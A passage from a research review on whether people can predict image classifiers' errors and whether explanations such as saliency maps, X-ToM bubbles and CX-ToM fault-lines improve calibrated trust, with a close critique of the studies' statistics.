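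The same advantage helps with ordinary errors. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), people tried to guess the wrong labels that a classifier had given to randomly selected pictures. In the second experiment, participants who were given no explanation guessed correctly 73 percent of the time. In a sample of 200 such pictures, more than half of the errors probably occurred because two things look alike. Someone who knows that a classifier has mislabelled a photograph of a wolf can reasonably guess "husky", but this doesn't help them predict which photographs of wolves it will mislabel.

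### Sixty pictures with feedback

People got better during the experiment with coloured static, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that training might improve this ability. But all eight static images stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out those they had already picked. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of practice more directly, using ordinary photographs.

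The classifier sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball", and most of the "not baseball" photographs showed other sports. For each of 60 photographs, 149 people gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then saw its answer. The photographs came in three blocks of 20. The classifier was more than 90 percent accurate on its full collection, but the researchers chose photographs so that it was right on 14 in each block and wrong on 6. In each block, it missed three baseball photographs and labelled three others as baseball by mistake.

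One group saw only the photograph. From the second block on, the other group also saw its four "nearest neighbours", the photographs in the collection that the classifier processed most similarly. To find them, the researchers took the 4,096 numbers that the classifier's network produces for each photograph, used a program to reduce them to two coordinates, and picked the four closest points. They deliberately chose many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category. For example, a baseball picture might have three soccer pictures among its four neighbours.

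| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours shown in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

A person who always expected the right label would score 14. The group without neighbours never reached this score, and the group with neighbours only just passed it. Practice alone added 1.4 correct predictions in the second block, and more than a third of that gain disappeared in the third. Glasgow and colleagues also mention their earlier experiment, from 2019, in which people did not learn to predict a classifier at all. Sixty pictures may be too few. One participant wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion". Some of the more accurate participants did revise their ideas, and one decided that the field and the uniforms influenced the classifier more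 than bats and gloves did.

The scores don't prove that people lacked insight, because they measure the share of guesses that were right, which has the weakness described in the previous section. Suppose one person foresaw four of the six errors but wrongly doubted five of the fourteen correct labels, while another foresaw one error and wrongly doubted two correct labels. Both would score 13 out of 20, though the first has some insight into the classifier and the second has almost none.

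The neighbours helped, apparently because people treated them as a hint about the photograph in front of them. People who saw neighbours did better than the other group when most of the neighbours belonged to the category the classifier was going to choose, and worse when few did. It is harder to tell whether they also came to understand the classifier better, because the experiment had no later block without neighbours.

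Seeing the neighbours made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves. People without neighbours labelled about 98 percent of the photographs correctly. The other group started at 98.9 percent, fell to 92.4 percent when the neighbours appeared, and was at 93.4 percent in the last block. On one photograph, only 56 percent of those who saw the neighbours gave the right label, against 99 percent of those who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the classifier did, and describe them as "mechanomorphizing" themselves. A simpler possibility is that some people answered for the whole row of pictures instead of the one at the top. Either way, the side effect is awkward, because these people were much better than the classifier at recognising baseball in these photographs, and a supervisor whose judgement moves towards the classifier's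 is less able to catch its errors.

### When "hard for me" means "hard for it"

Many people who know nothing about a classifier seem to predict its mistakes from how they would judge the images themselves. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, note that people tend to assume an AI's decision process mirrors their own. Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks*, found that people's expectations of classifiers matched human error more closely than they matched what the classifiers did. Whether this assumption misleads people depends on how much human and machine errors overlap.

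Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared thirteen classifiers with human annotators on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats, frogs and trucks. The annotators were about 82 percent accurate and the classifiers between 84.5 and 90 percent. The classifiers also did badly on pictures that people took a long time to label or disagreed about. But pictures that were hard for the classifiers were only slightly harder for people. For every 10 points that the classifiers' accuracy rose between the pictures that were hard for them and those that were easy, human accuracy rose by only about 1. Careless annotators may account for part of this, since they would make mistakes on hard and easy pictures alike.

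A classifier is more likely to fail on pictures that people find hard, but it can still make most of its errors on pictures that people find easy. Suppose that people find 100 of 1,000 pictures hard, and that a classifier gets 40 of those wrong along with 60 of the other 900. It is six times as likely to fail on a hard picture as on an easy one. Yet a person who expects it to fail on exactly the hard pictures will miss 60 of its 100 errors, for a JNT of 40 percent. The missed errors are the ones a person could most easily have corrected, because the right answer looked obvious.

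*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used existing data on how people label pictures with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, including blur, noise and low contrast. It grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, then measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers fail on the same pictures. Accuracy broadly fell for both people and models as the distortions became more severe, so people can reasonably expect a model to fail more often on badly blurred pictures. Predicting which of those pictures it will get wrong is harder. One person's errors were a better guide to another person's errors than to those of almost any model. For older networks such as VGG and ResNet, error consistency with people was moderate under mild distortion but close to zero under heavy blur or noise.

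Training can even make classifiers better than people at labelling pictures that people find hard to make out. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) used classifiers trained on noisy pictures. People did better than these classifiers when the noise was light, but worse than most of them when it was heavy. From a related set of 4,800 images, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* gives examples that at most one person in six labelled correctly but that were relatively easy for classifiers. Someone who expected a classifier to fail on those pictures because they were hard to make out would have been wrong nearly every time, and could not have known this without learning about the classifier's training.

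Such differences arise partly because people and networks use different features of a picture. *Extreme image transformations affect humans and machines differently* (2023) reports that people rely on the outlines of objects, while networks rely more on colour and texture. An unusual texture on a familiar shape should therefore be a better sign that a network will make a mistake than a general impression that the picture is difficult. The straw umbrella is a good example, since people recognise its shape at once.

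### Newer models

Nearly all of these experiments with people used classifiers older than the current vision-language models, and comparable experiments on the newer systems are hard to find. People may be a little better at predicting the newer systems' mistakes. Of the three families that Xu and colleagues compared, early vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP had the most consistently human-like errors across mild and severe distortions, although people's errors resembled each other's more closely. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026), which included several transformer-based models, also found that people were much more accurate than the models in the categories that were hardest for the models. People would again have little reason to expect errors in those categories.

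*IKIWISI* (2025) comes closest to testing this with the newer systems, but its participants rated a vision-language model's reliability after seeing its outputs. They usually recognised within two minutes when a model was answering at random, and took longer to judge models that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. These ratings measure perceived overall accuracy, so they don't show whether people could predict which images a model would get wrong.

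The errors of newer models are predictable, at least in principle. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small program trained to predict, from the input alone, whether each of three vision-language models would answer a question about a picture wrongly. Given one question a model got wrong and one it got right, the program rated the first as riskier about 80 percent of the time. However, the program learned from examples of the models' failures, which an untrained person has never seen.

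## Collaborative games in which people predict what the machine will recognise

Watching a classifier sort 60 sports photographs taught people little about when it would fail. Akula and colleagues tried more active teaching, in which people first solve a problem with a machine's help and then predict the machine's results. Their 2019 system, X-ToM, teaches people about a program that finds body parts in sports photographs. Their 2021 system, CX-ToM, covers ordinary ImageNet classifiers, mainly VGG-16. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. Both systems choose each explanation based on an estimate of what the user has understood so far.

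### Asking about a blurred photograph

In the first phase of the X-ToM game, a player sees a blurred photograph and has to answer a question about it, like whether the person is running or walking. The machine has the sharp original. The player picks questions from a list, such as where the left arm is, and the machine answers by sharpening a circular patch of the blurred photograph, called a bubble.

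The program that reads the sharp photograph produces a map of the body parts it detects and the links between them, rather than a single label. It works from a diagram of how the human body divides into parts and what forms each part can take. It can find a part directly from the pixels, by combining smaller parts (two arms and a torso make an upper body), or by working down from a larger part (the outline of the lower body suggests where the right leg is).

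Another program chooses the position, size and sharpness of each bubble. It learned to do this by trial and error in games with about 2,400 online workers. Its reward rose when players answered correctly, felt confident and rated the bubbles highly. Akula and colleagues also wanted to penalise it for revealing too much, but their printed formula sets the penalty at 0.34 for the smallest, blurriest bubble and only 0.14 for the largest, sharpest one. This may just be a misprint.

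In 500 test games, players answered correctly 81.3 percent of the time, with an average of 10.5 bubbles. With a version that kept no estimate of the player's understanding, they were right 77.1 percent of the time, but it used 28 bubbles. When three graduate students chose the bubbles, players were right 78.9 percent of the time with 6. So the estimate made the explanations shorter, though not as short as human ones. None of these figures measures trust, because a player can recognise a runner from a few sharp patches without learning how the machine finds legs.

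### From predictions to a score

The second phase tests what the player has learned about the machine, using new, sharp photographs of the same kind of activity. In one question, the player sees four photographs and says in which of them the machine can correctly detect the person's left arm. In others, the player identifies which parts of a photograph matter most when the machine recognises that someone is running.

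The game involves three representations, each a map of body parts:

- the machine's reading of the photograph
- the player's model of the machine, which the researchers reconstruct from the player's predictions
- the machine's model of the player, which is its estimate of what the player has seen and understood

The trust scores compare the player's model of the machine with the machine's actual reading. Suppose a photograph has six body parts to find:

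| Body part | What the machine does | What the player expected |
|---|---|---|
| Head | detects it | detection |
| Torso | detects it | detection |
| Left arm | detects it | detection |
| Right leg | detects it | failure |
| Right arm | misses it | detection |
| Left leg | misses it | failure |

The player expected three of the four detections, for a justified positive trust (JPT) of 75 percent, and one of the two failures, for a justified negative trust (JNT) of 50 percent. X-ToM's "reliance" is the share of all parts on which the player's expectation matched the result, here four out of six, or 67 percent. Elsewhere, "reliance" means leaving a task to the machine, which this share does not measure.

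Akula and colleagues describe this reliance score as proportional to the sum of JPT and JNT, but that is true only if the machine misses as many parts as it detects. In the example, the reliance score is 67 percent, while half the sum is 62.5 percent. People who blindly trust an accurate machine will get a high reliance score, just as they would get a high share of right guesses in any prediction task.

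The full formulas average the results over all games and also count the links between parts. They add the results for the three ways of finding a part without dividing by three, so a perfect score is 100 percent only if each part counts under exactly one of them. The machine's model of the player only guides the choice of bubbles and doesn't appear in the formulas, although Akula and colleagues describe their measure as a comparison of all three representations.

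### The test with 120 people

For the main trust experiment, Akula and colleagues recruited 120 people from a university psychology department's pool of volunteers, none with a background in computer vision. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group learned about the machine through X-ToM's bubbles, another saw only the machine's answers, and the last saw the answers with saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influenced each answer. Everyone then took the prediction test.

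The X-ToM group scored significantly higher than both other groups on JPT, JNT and "reliance", with p-values below 0.01. People who saw saliency maps did no better than people who saw answers alone. A plausible reason is that a saliency map shows where the machine found its evidence but not how it used it. People can't tell from a bright patch over a runner's left arm whether the machine will find the arm in the next photograph, where the runner's body hides half of it.

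The rise in JNT is the most interesting result for calibration, because people who merely became more trusting would have gained on JPT and lost on JNT. Gains on both suggest that people got better at telling the machine's successes from its failures. But the results appear only in a bar chart, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. X-ToM's explanations illustrate the three ways in which the machine finds parts, and the test covers the same three. Saliency maps don't distinguish between them, so the test may have favoured the X-ToM group. The version without a model of the player was used in the blurred-photograph games but not in this experiment, so the gain could come from the bubbles alone rather than from theory of mind. And with roughly 40 people in each group, a small benefit from saliency maps could easily go unnoticed.

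### Explaining ImageNet labels with fault-lines

CX-ToM replaces the bubbles with statements about what would change a label. If a classifier labels an animal a goat, the statement might be that adding wool and removing the beard and horns would change the label to "sheep". Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020) had introduced these explanations in *CoCoX* and called them "fault-lines", a term from psychology for the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

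To produce a fault-line, the system first collects the image regions that most influence the classifier and groups similar ones into concepts such as stripes or wool. It measures how strongly each concept pushes the classifier towards each category. Then it searches for the smallest set of concepts that, if added or removed, would change the label from one chosen category to another. It makes these changes to the numbers inside the network and does not produce an edited image.

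The system uses its model of the user to choose which alternative category to compare with the classifier's label. Suppose the classifier has labelled a picture "woman". If the user seems to doubt that the classifier can tell women from men, the system explains what separates "woman" from "man". If the user seems to doubt that the classifier can recognise people at all, the system compares "woman" with "deer".

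Akula and colleagues tested CX-ToM on VGG-16 with 80 randomly chosen ImageNet categories. They compared it with nine other kinds of explanation and with no explanation, using separate groups of 12 non-experts and, for all but one method, 5 experts who had experience of training image classifiers. Each person studied 25 images with VGG-16's labels and, except in the no-explanation group, an explanation of each label. Then came eight new images without labels or explanations, and the person had to say what VGG-16 would call each one. The table gives each group's "justified trust" in percent:

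| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 ± 2.7 | 28.1 ± 4.1 |
| CAM (saliency) | 24.0 ± 1.9 | 37.1 ± 3.9 |
| Grad-CAM (saliency) | 29.2 ± 3.1 | 39.1 ± 2.1 |
| LRP (saliency) | 31.1 ± 2.5 | 51.1 ± 3.1 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency) | 37.6 ± 2.9 | 40.7 ± 2.1 |
| SHAP (saliency) | 40.9 ± 2.0 | not tested |
| LIME (saliency) | 46.1 ± 1.2 | 42.1 ± 3.1 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 49.7 ± 3.3 | 55.1 ± 3.3 |
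| CVE (changes to the image) | 50.9 ± 3.0 | 64.5 ± 3.7 |
| CEM (features present and absent) | 51.0 ± 2.1 | 61.1 ± 2.2 |
| Fault-lines without a user model | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 70.5 ± 1.3 |
| CX-ToM | 72.1 ± 1.1 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |

The six saliency methods find influential regions in different ways. Grad-CAM, for example, measures how sensitive a category's score is to the values in the network's last set of pattern maps, and colours the regions that matter most. LIME alters patches of the picture and fits a simple model to how the classifier's output changes.

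In both columns, the explanations that mention concepts or possible changes scored higher than the saliency maps, and fault-lines scored highest. Adding the model of the user to the fault-lines raised the score by only 3 points for non-experts and 4 for experts. If these averages are sound, most of the benefit came from the fault-lines and little from theory of mind.

The comparison somewhat favoured the researchers' own method. They removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to do it, and they mention no similar cleaning for the rival explanations. A user of the fully automatic system would presumably see some bad fault-lines.

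### What the 72 percent measures

Akula and colleagues define justified trust as the percentage of correctly labelled images on which the person expected success (JPT) plus the percentage of wrongly labelled images on which the person expected failure (JNT). This sum runs from 0 to 200, and anyone who ignores the pictures scores 100 on average. By that definition, every group in the table did worse than chance, and the people who studied VGG-16 without explanations did much worse, which is hard to believe.

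The percentages in the table are probably a different score, the share of images on which people correctly named VGG-16's label. People had to name that label in the test, and the published figure for random guessing is 6.6 percent, which would fit a choice among about 15 labels. (With all 80 categories to choose from, it would be 1.25 percent.) If the percentages are that share, they combine VGG-16's successes and failures into one number, and there is no separate JNT to show whether anyone learned to predict a mistake.

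As in any label test, people can score well just by naming the objects. VGG-16 labels a little over 70 percent of ImageNet's standard test pictures correctly, so on a random set of them, a person who only named the objects correctly could score as well as the CX-ToM groups. A fault-line can also teach people about the categories. In one published example, removing woolliness and adding a black and white pattern would turn "deerhound" into "greyhound". A person who learns from this how to tell the two breeds apart will correctly predict the classifier's label more often, even without knowing when it confuses them.

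The low score of the no-explanation group complicates this reading, because those people could name objects too. Perhaps the test used many images that VGG-16 got wrong, or categories that few people can tell apart. Knowing how many of the eight labels were wrong would help to settle this, but the published description doesn't give that number.

### Spreads that are too small

The table's ± figures are labelled as standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores differ, but they are too small for this kind of test. With eight images marked right or wrong, each person's score must be a multiple of 12.5 percent. The closest that 12 people could come to CX-ToM's average of 72.1 percent is 71.9 percent, and their scores would differ least if nine people got six images right and three got five. Even then, the standard deviation would be 5.7 percentage points, about five times the reported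 1.1.

The figures may be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of a group's average and are smaller. But the standard error in the same most uniform case would be 1.6, which is still more than 1.1. LIME's 1.2 for non-experts is also too small on either reading.

Many of the averages also could not have come from the test as Akula and colleagues describe it. Twelve people answering eight questions give 96 answers. Twenty right answers would be 20.8 percent and twenty-one would be 21.9 percent, so no number of right answers gives the 21.4 percent in the table. Nine of the twelve non-expert averages fail this check, as do all eleven expert averages, which should be multiples of 2.5 percent. Several questions per image or a different scoring rule could produce such figures.

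If each person in the CX-ToM group had a 72 percent chance of being right on each image, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the group's average would have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. So if the averages are roughly right, the 51-point gap between CX-ToM and no explanation is far too big to be luck. The 3-point gain from the user model could easily be luck, and so could the experts' better results with LRP than with LIME, which Akula and colleagues present as a preference.

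Their results also only partly support their conclusion that saliency maps such as CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did not differ significantly from no explanation. The conclusion is plausible for CAM, which raised the non-experts' score by less than 3 points. But SmoothGrad raised it by 16, which is about four standard errors even if the ± figures are standard errors, and LIME more than doubled it. On these numbers, some saliency maps helped a good deal, though less than fault-lines did.

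Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other networks, ResNet-50 and PACNet, and CX-ToM again scored highest, with averages between 54.8 and 59.8 percent. These groups had only four non-experts or two experts each, and there was no group without explanations. Non-experts predicted ResNet-50 less well than VGG-16 (58.3 against 72.1 percent), even though ResNet-50 is more accurate, but with four people in a group the difference may be due to chance.

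### Choosing between AlexNet and ResNet-50

In another small experiment, Akula and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two classifiers. Participants saw labels and explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate ResNet-50, judged which network was more reliable, and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. The experiment used only images that both networks had labelled correctly, so participants had to judge by the explanations.

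People who saw CX-ToM's explanations chose ResNet-50, the better network, with an average confidence of 7.7. Those who saw TCAV, CEM or Grad-CAM also chose it, but with confidence of 4.9, 4.2 and 2.6 respectively. The remaining groups failed to identify it as the better network.

Each group had four people, and it isn't clear how many had to choose ResNet-50 for the group to succeed. If three were enough, a group that guessed would succeed 31 percent of the time, so one or two of the four successes could be luck. The high confidence of the CX-ToM group is harder to attribute to luck. But the experiment doesn't measure calibration, because people can know that ResNet-50 is better than AlexNet and still trust both far too much. In ordinary use people would also see the models' mistakes, which are probably a more direct guide to accuracy than any explanation.

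### Repeats and later uses

No other laboratory seems to have repeated either of the main experiments. *Explainable AI as Collaborative Task Solving*, a shorter paper by Akula, Liu and colleagues, reports the same 120-person test, and the CX-ToM paper reports it again, so the three accounts describe one experiment. The researchers also tested small groups over several sessions and found that scores rose.

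*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), by two members of the original team, is the closest thing to a repeat of the study. It tested 180 people, in nine groups of about 20, on a VGG-16 network that identified birds. Five groups saw saliency maps, three saw TCAV, CEM or CVE explanations, and one saw no explanations. JPT, JNT and "reliance" were no higher with saliency maps than without explanations, while TCAV and CVE did better than saliency maps.

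This supports the original finding about saliency maps, with larger groups than in the CX-ToM experiment. But Akula and Zhu give no figures for the trust scores, and their results don't fully agree with the earlier ones. LIME was among the maps that made no significant difference, although it had more than doubled the non-experts' score in the CX-ToM experiment. Akula and Zhu also repeated the reliability comparison, adding VGG-16 to AlexNet and ResNet-50, and this time none of the saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, did better than no explanation. They didn't test bubbles or fault-lines, so the evidence that the team's own methods work better still comes from the original experiments.

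*Towards a Novel Measure of User Trust in XAI Systems* (2024) presents a similar way of scoring trust, but demonstrates it only with three invented users, so it adds no evidence about how real people behave.

### Understanding a machine and depending on it

The scores in these games measure how well a person understands the machine, not how willing the person is to depend on it. If a classifier is right half the time and a person correctly predicts its every success and failure, that person scores 100 percent on JPT, JNT and "reliance", but might sensibly refuse to use the classifier. Conversely, a person might accept every label from a plant app without knowing when it fails.

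In neither test could people leave a task to the machine or accept its label, and a wrong prediction about the machine had no practical consequences. Players in the first phase of X-ToM did depend on the machine, but they had to, because it had the only sharp copy of the photograph. *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention* (2023), which cites the team's work, uses "reliance" in the usual sense. Higher reliance in that sense is quite different from a higher "reliance" score in X-ToM.

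This kind of understanding could reasonably be called trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a credit-scoring model that is more accurate for some groups of people than for others. A user who learns which groups these are can better anticipate when the model will be right, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is very close to case-by-case calibration. This knowledge is valuable, but people who have it may not act on it.

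Akula and colleagues justify their measure partly by citing earlier work in which trust rises with understanding of a system and with the ability to predict its performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found the opposite for prediction. People who gave the system higher trust ratings predicted it less accurately, while people who rated it as more predictable did moderately better. This is only a correlation and may not hold for other systems, but it means that high JPT and JNT scores can't be taken as a sign that a person feels much trust.

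## Whether explanations help people predict right and wrong answers

Several teams besides the X-ToM group have tested whether explanations bring people's trust closer to a classifier's accuracy, and their results conflict. One difficulty is that an explanation can separately change how often people expect the classifier to succeed, how many of its successes they predict (JPT), and how many of its errors they predict (JNT). If people become more trusting or more doubtful in general, all three change, but people get no better at predicting which answers will be right.

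### Showing people that the machine sees differently

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, showed each participant about 150 photographs and asked which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each one. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the photographs. For those, the options were the network's label and the correct one, so participants who chose the correct label were predicting that the network had got it right.

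The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted 85.3 percent of the network's correct answers but only 32.5 percent of its errors. The more familiar a category was, the more correct answers people predicted and the more errors they missed. This pattern would result if people gave their own answer and assumed that the network agreed.

Another 66 people saw saliency maps and example images. For instance, the network had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the map showed that this label depended more on the weathervane than on the building. Beside it were two photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, chosen because they led a simulated learner to give the same answer as the network. This group predicted 44.0 percent of the network's errors and 78.9 percent of its correct answers.

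These averages imply that d', the measure of discrimination, rose only from about 0.60 to 0.65, while c, the measure of leaning towards trust, moved from −0.75 to −0.48. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more suspicious of the classifier's answers in general, without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Folke and colleagues, from the same group, separated maps from examples and added misleading photographs, the natural adversarial examples that fool many classifiers. They divided 160 people equally between four conditions. Everyone judged 89 photographs: 30 that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, 29 ordinary errors and 30 misleading photographs. The published results are coefficients of a statistical model, which imply these chances of a correct prediction for a typical participant and category:

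| Explanation | Network right | Ordinary error | Misleading photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Saliency maps helped people foresee many more of the classifier's errors, but made them slightly worse at foreseeing its successes. For successes and misleading photographs together, d', which measures how well people told correct labels from wrong ones, rose from about 1.3 to 1.6 with maps. It fell to 0.8 with examples, because the examples made people doubt too many correct labels. On misleading photographs, the maps' benefit was roughly twice that of the examples, judging by the coefficients Folke and colleagues report, although they describe it as about four times. Even with maps, a typical person missed about half of the errors.

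The maps helped more with misleading photographs than with ordinary errors, perhaps because they showed that the network was responding to strange features. This difference may not be reliable, since pilot work in a later study by the group, *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), found no clear distinction between the two kinds of error.

### Explanations that people believe too easily

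In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each to compare four explanation methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet matches parts of a picture to parts of training pictures, and ProtoTree makes such comparisons one at a time, following a branching path to a label. The researchers hid the category names so that people had to judge by the explanations.

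In the "agreement" task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The last column gives the d' calculated from the averages.

| Explanation and pictures | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
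| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust. But they had no group without explanations, because the category names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The participants may have already expected the machine to be right before they saw any explanations, as Yang and colleagues' participants did. The evidence that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones is better, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with a group without explanations.

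In a second task, people saw the explanations for four possible labels side by side and picked the correct label. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird images, they succeeded 71.2 percent of the time when the network was right but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On the wrong predictions, they identified the network's own choice 53.6 percent of the time, so the heatmaps gave them some idea of what the network would answer but almost no help in judging whether that answer was correct.

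Participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing its content. It cites an experiment in which people dealt best with an AI's wrong predictions in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

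An inaccurate explanation can also mislead careful readers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined networks that attribute their decisions to parts of an object. When a part was painted over with a uniform colour, existing models still assigned it 75 to 95 percent of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the picture. Someone who concludes from such an explanation that a bird's wing decided the label may well predict the wrong answer when the next bird's wing is hidden.

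### Where the classifier looks and what it finds there

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang tested saliency maps on a harder task. Participants were told the correct label for an image and asked to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were drawn at random from ImageNet's categories. The explanation group saw five saliency maps for each image, made by three methods.

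The maps made people worse at predicting whether the classifier's answers were right or wrong. In the better-controlled second experiment, two separate groups of workers judged the same 200 pictures, and accuracy was 63 percent with maps and 73 percent without. The first experiment found 73 percent with maps and 81 percent without, but it used different pictures for the two conditions and let workers take part in both.

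The harm came mainly from two kinds of error. When the classifier had confused things that look alike, people's accuracy fell from 84 to 66 percent with the maps. When it had probably relied on the setting, such as a bathroom that suggested "shower curtain", their accuracy fell from 59 to 41 percent. When it had judged by only part of an object, the maps seemed to help slightly (57 percent compared with 52), though this could be chance. With random alternatives, people could often solve the lookalike cases by choosing whatever most resembled the whole object, and maps that blacked out much of the picture may have distracted them from this.

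Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested what people remember once the explanation is gone. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, each with two possible labels. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the labels of seven new pictures without maps, and went through this cycle three times. One group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions and had nothing to do with the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for some of the groups:

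| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

The husky and wolf classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds such as snow or grass. The researchers made half of its labels wrong, so a person who just named the animal would score about 50 percent. People shown Grad-CAM explanations scored 84.1 percent, which is good evidence that they had learned when the classifier would fail and so were calibrated case by case. The leaf result is harder to interpret, because people who learned to tell the two families apart would also get better at predicting an accurate classifier's answers.

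On the foxes, where half the labels were again wrong, none of the six saliency methods reliably helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of that part matter. If a map highlights the snow, people can infer the whole rule, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they can't tell whether the ears' width or their pointed tips mattered. They support this with the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. The explanation is promising but needs further tests, because the evidence comes from only three tasks.

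The usual technical test of a saliency map removes the highlighted pixels and checks how far the classifier's score drops. Maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people than maps that did worse, and were perhaps slightly less useful.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that saliency maps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

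### A guessing game with an unreliable partner

Users can sometimes question a system further before deciding whether to believe it. *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a game called ExAG. An AI secretly picks one of several similar photographs, and the player asks it questions in ordinary language to work out which one. The AI often answers wrongly, so the player must decide which answers to trust.

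In the main experiment, 69 online workers played 1,469 games, each with five photographs. They started each game with ten points and lost one for every question they asked. Blocks of five games without explanations alternated with blocks in which players saw heatmaps, the AI's answers to five related questions, or both. A control group never saw explanations. The related answers let players check whether the AI was consistent. In one game, these answers indicated a toilet in two of the photographs, though one probably showed only a bath or sink. The player asked about a sink instead of choosing the photograph with the obvious toilet, and won.

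Players who saw explanations won 69.3 percent of their games with them and 64.3 percent of their games without them. Ray and colleagues report a gain of 8.1 points, but their baseline is the first five games of all players, including those who never saw explanations. Related answers helped most, and players won 71.5 percent of games with them and 64.5 percent without. Heatmaps alone had no significant effect.

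When most of the AI's answers were wrong, players without explanations did much worse than usual. Those who received at least one good explanation did significantly better (p = 0.013), perhaps because they noticed doubtful answers and asked follow-up questions. The win rates appear only in a graph, and the comparison favours explanations because it leaves out games in which every explanation was poor.

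Independent raters judged how well each explanation fitted the picture, the question and the answer. Although explanations helped overall, players did markedly worse with incorrect explanations than with none, and correct explanations alone were not enough to raise the win rate. Ray and colleagues think a bad explanation can make a player disbelieve a correct answer.

In an earlier version, about 60 people could buy explanations with points. They won 47 percent of the games in which they bought explanations and 28 percent of the games in which they didn't. But players bought more explanations as they gained experience, so experience may account for some of the difference.

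### Scoring explanations and admitting limitations

In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to identify bad explanations from vision-language models, whose written explanations can sound convincing even when they describe things that aren't in the picture. Participants judged whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the photographs, as a blind user would have to.

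The researchers gave each explanation two scores. For "visual fidelity", GPT-4o turns the explanation's claims into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shadows suggest a high sun, and then answers them from the picture. The score is the share of claims that it confirms. "Contrastiveness" measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with all the possible answers:

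contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer ÷ total support for all answers

Showing people the product of the two scores beside the explanation raised their accuracy at judging the model by 11.1 percentage points and cut the share of wrong answers they believed by 15.4 points.

The scores were less informative about questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Only one of the three models tested had a reliably higher product of the scores for right answers than for wrong ones, and for GPT-4o the product was slightly lower for right answers. This is a serious weakness, since blind people are among the users who most need such a score.

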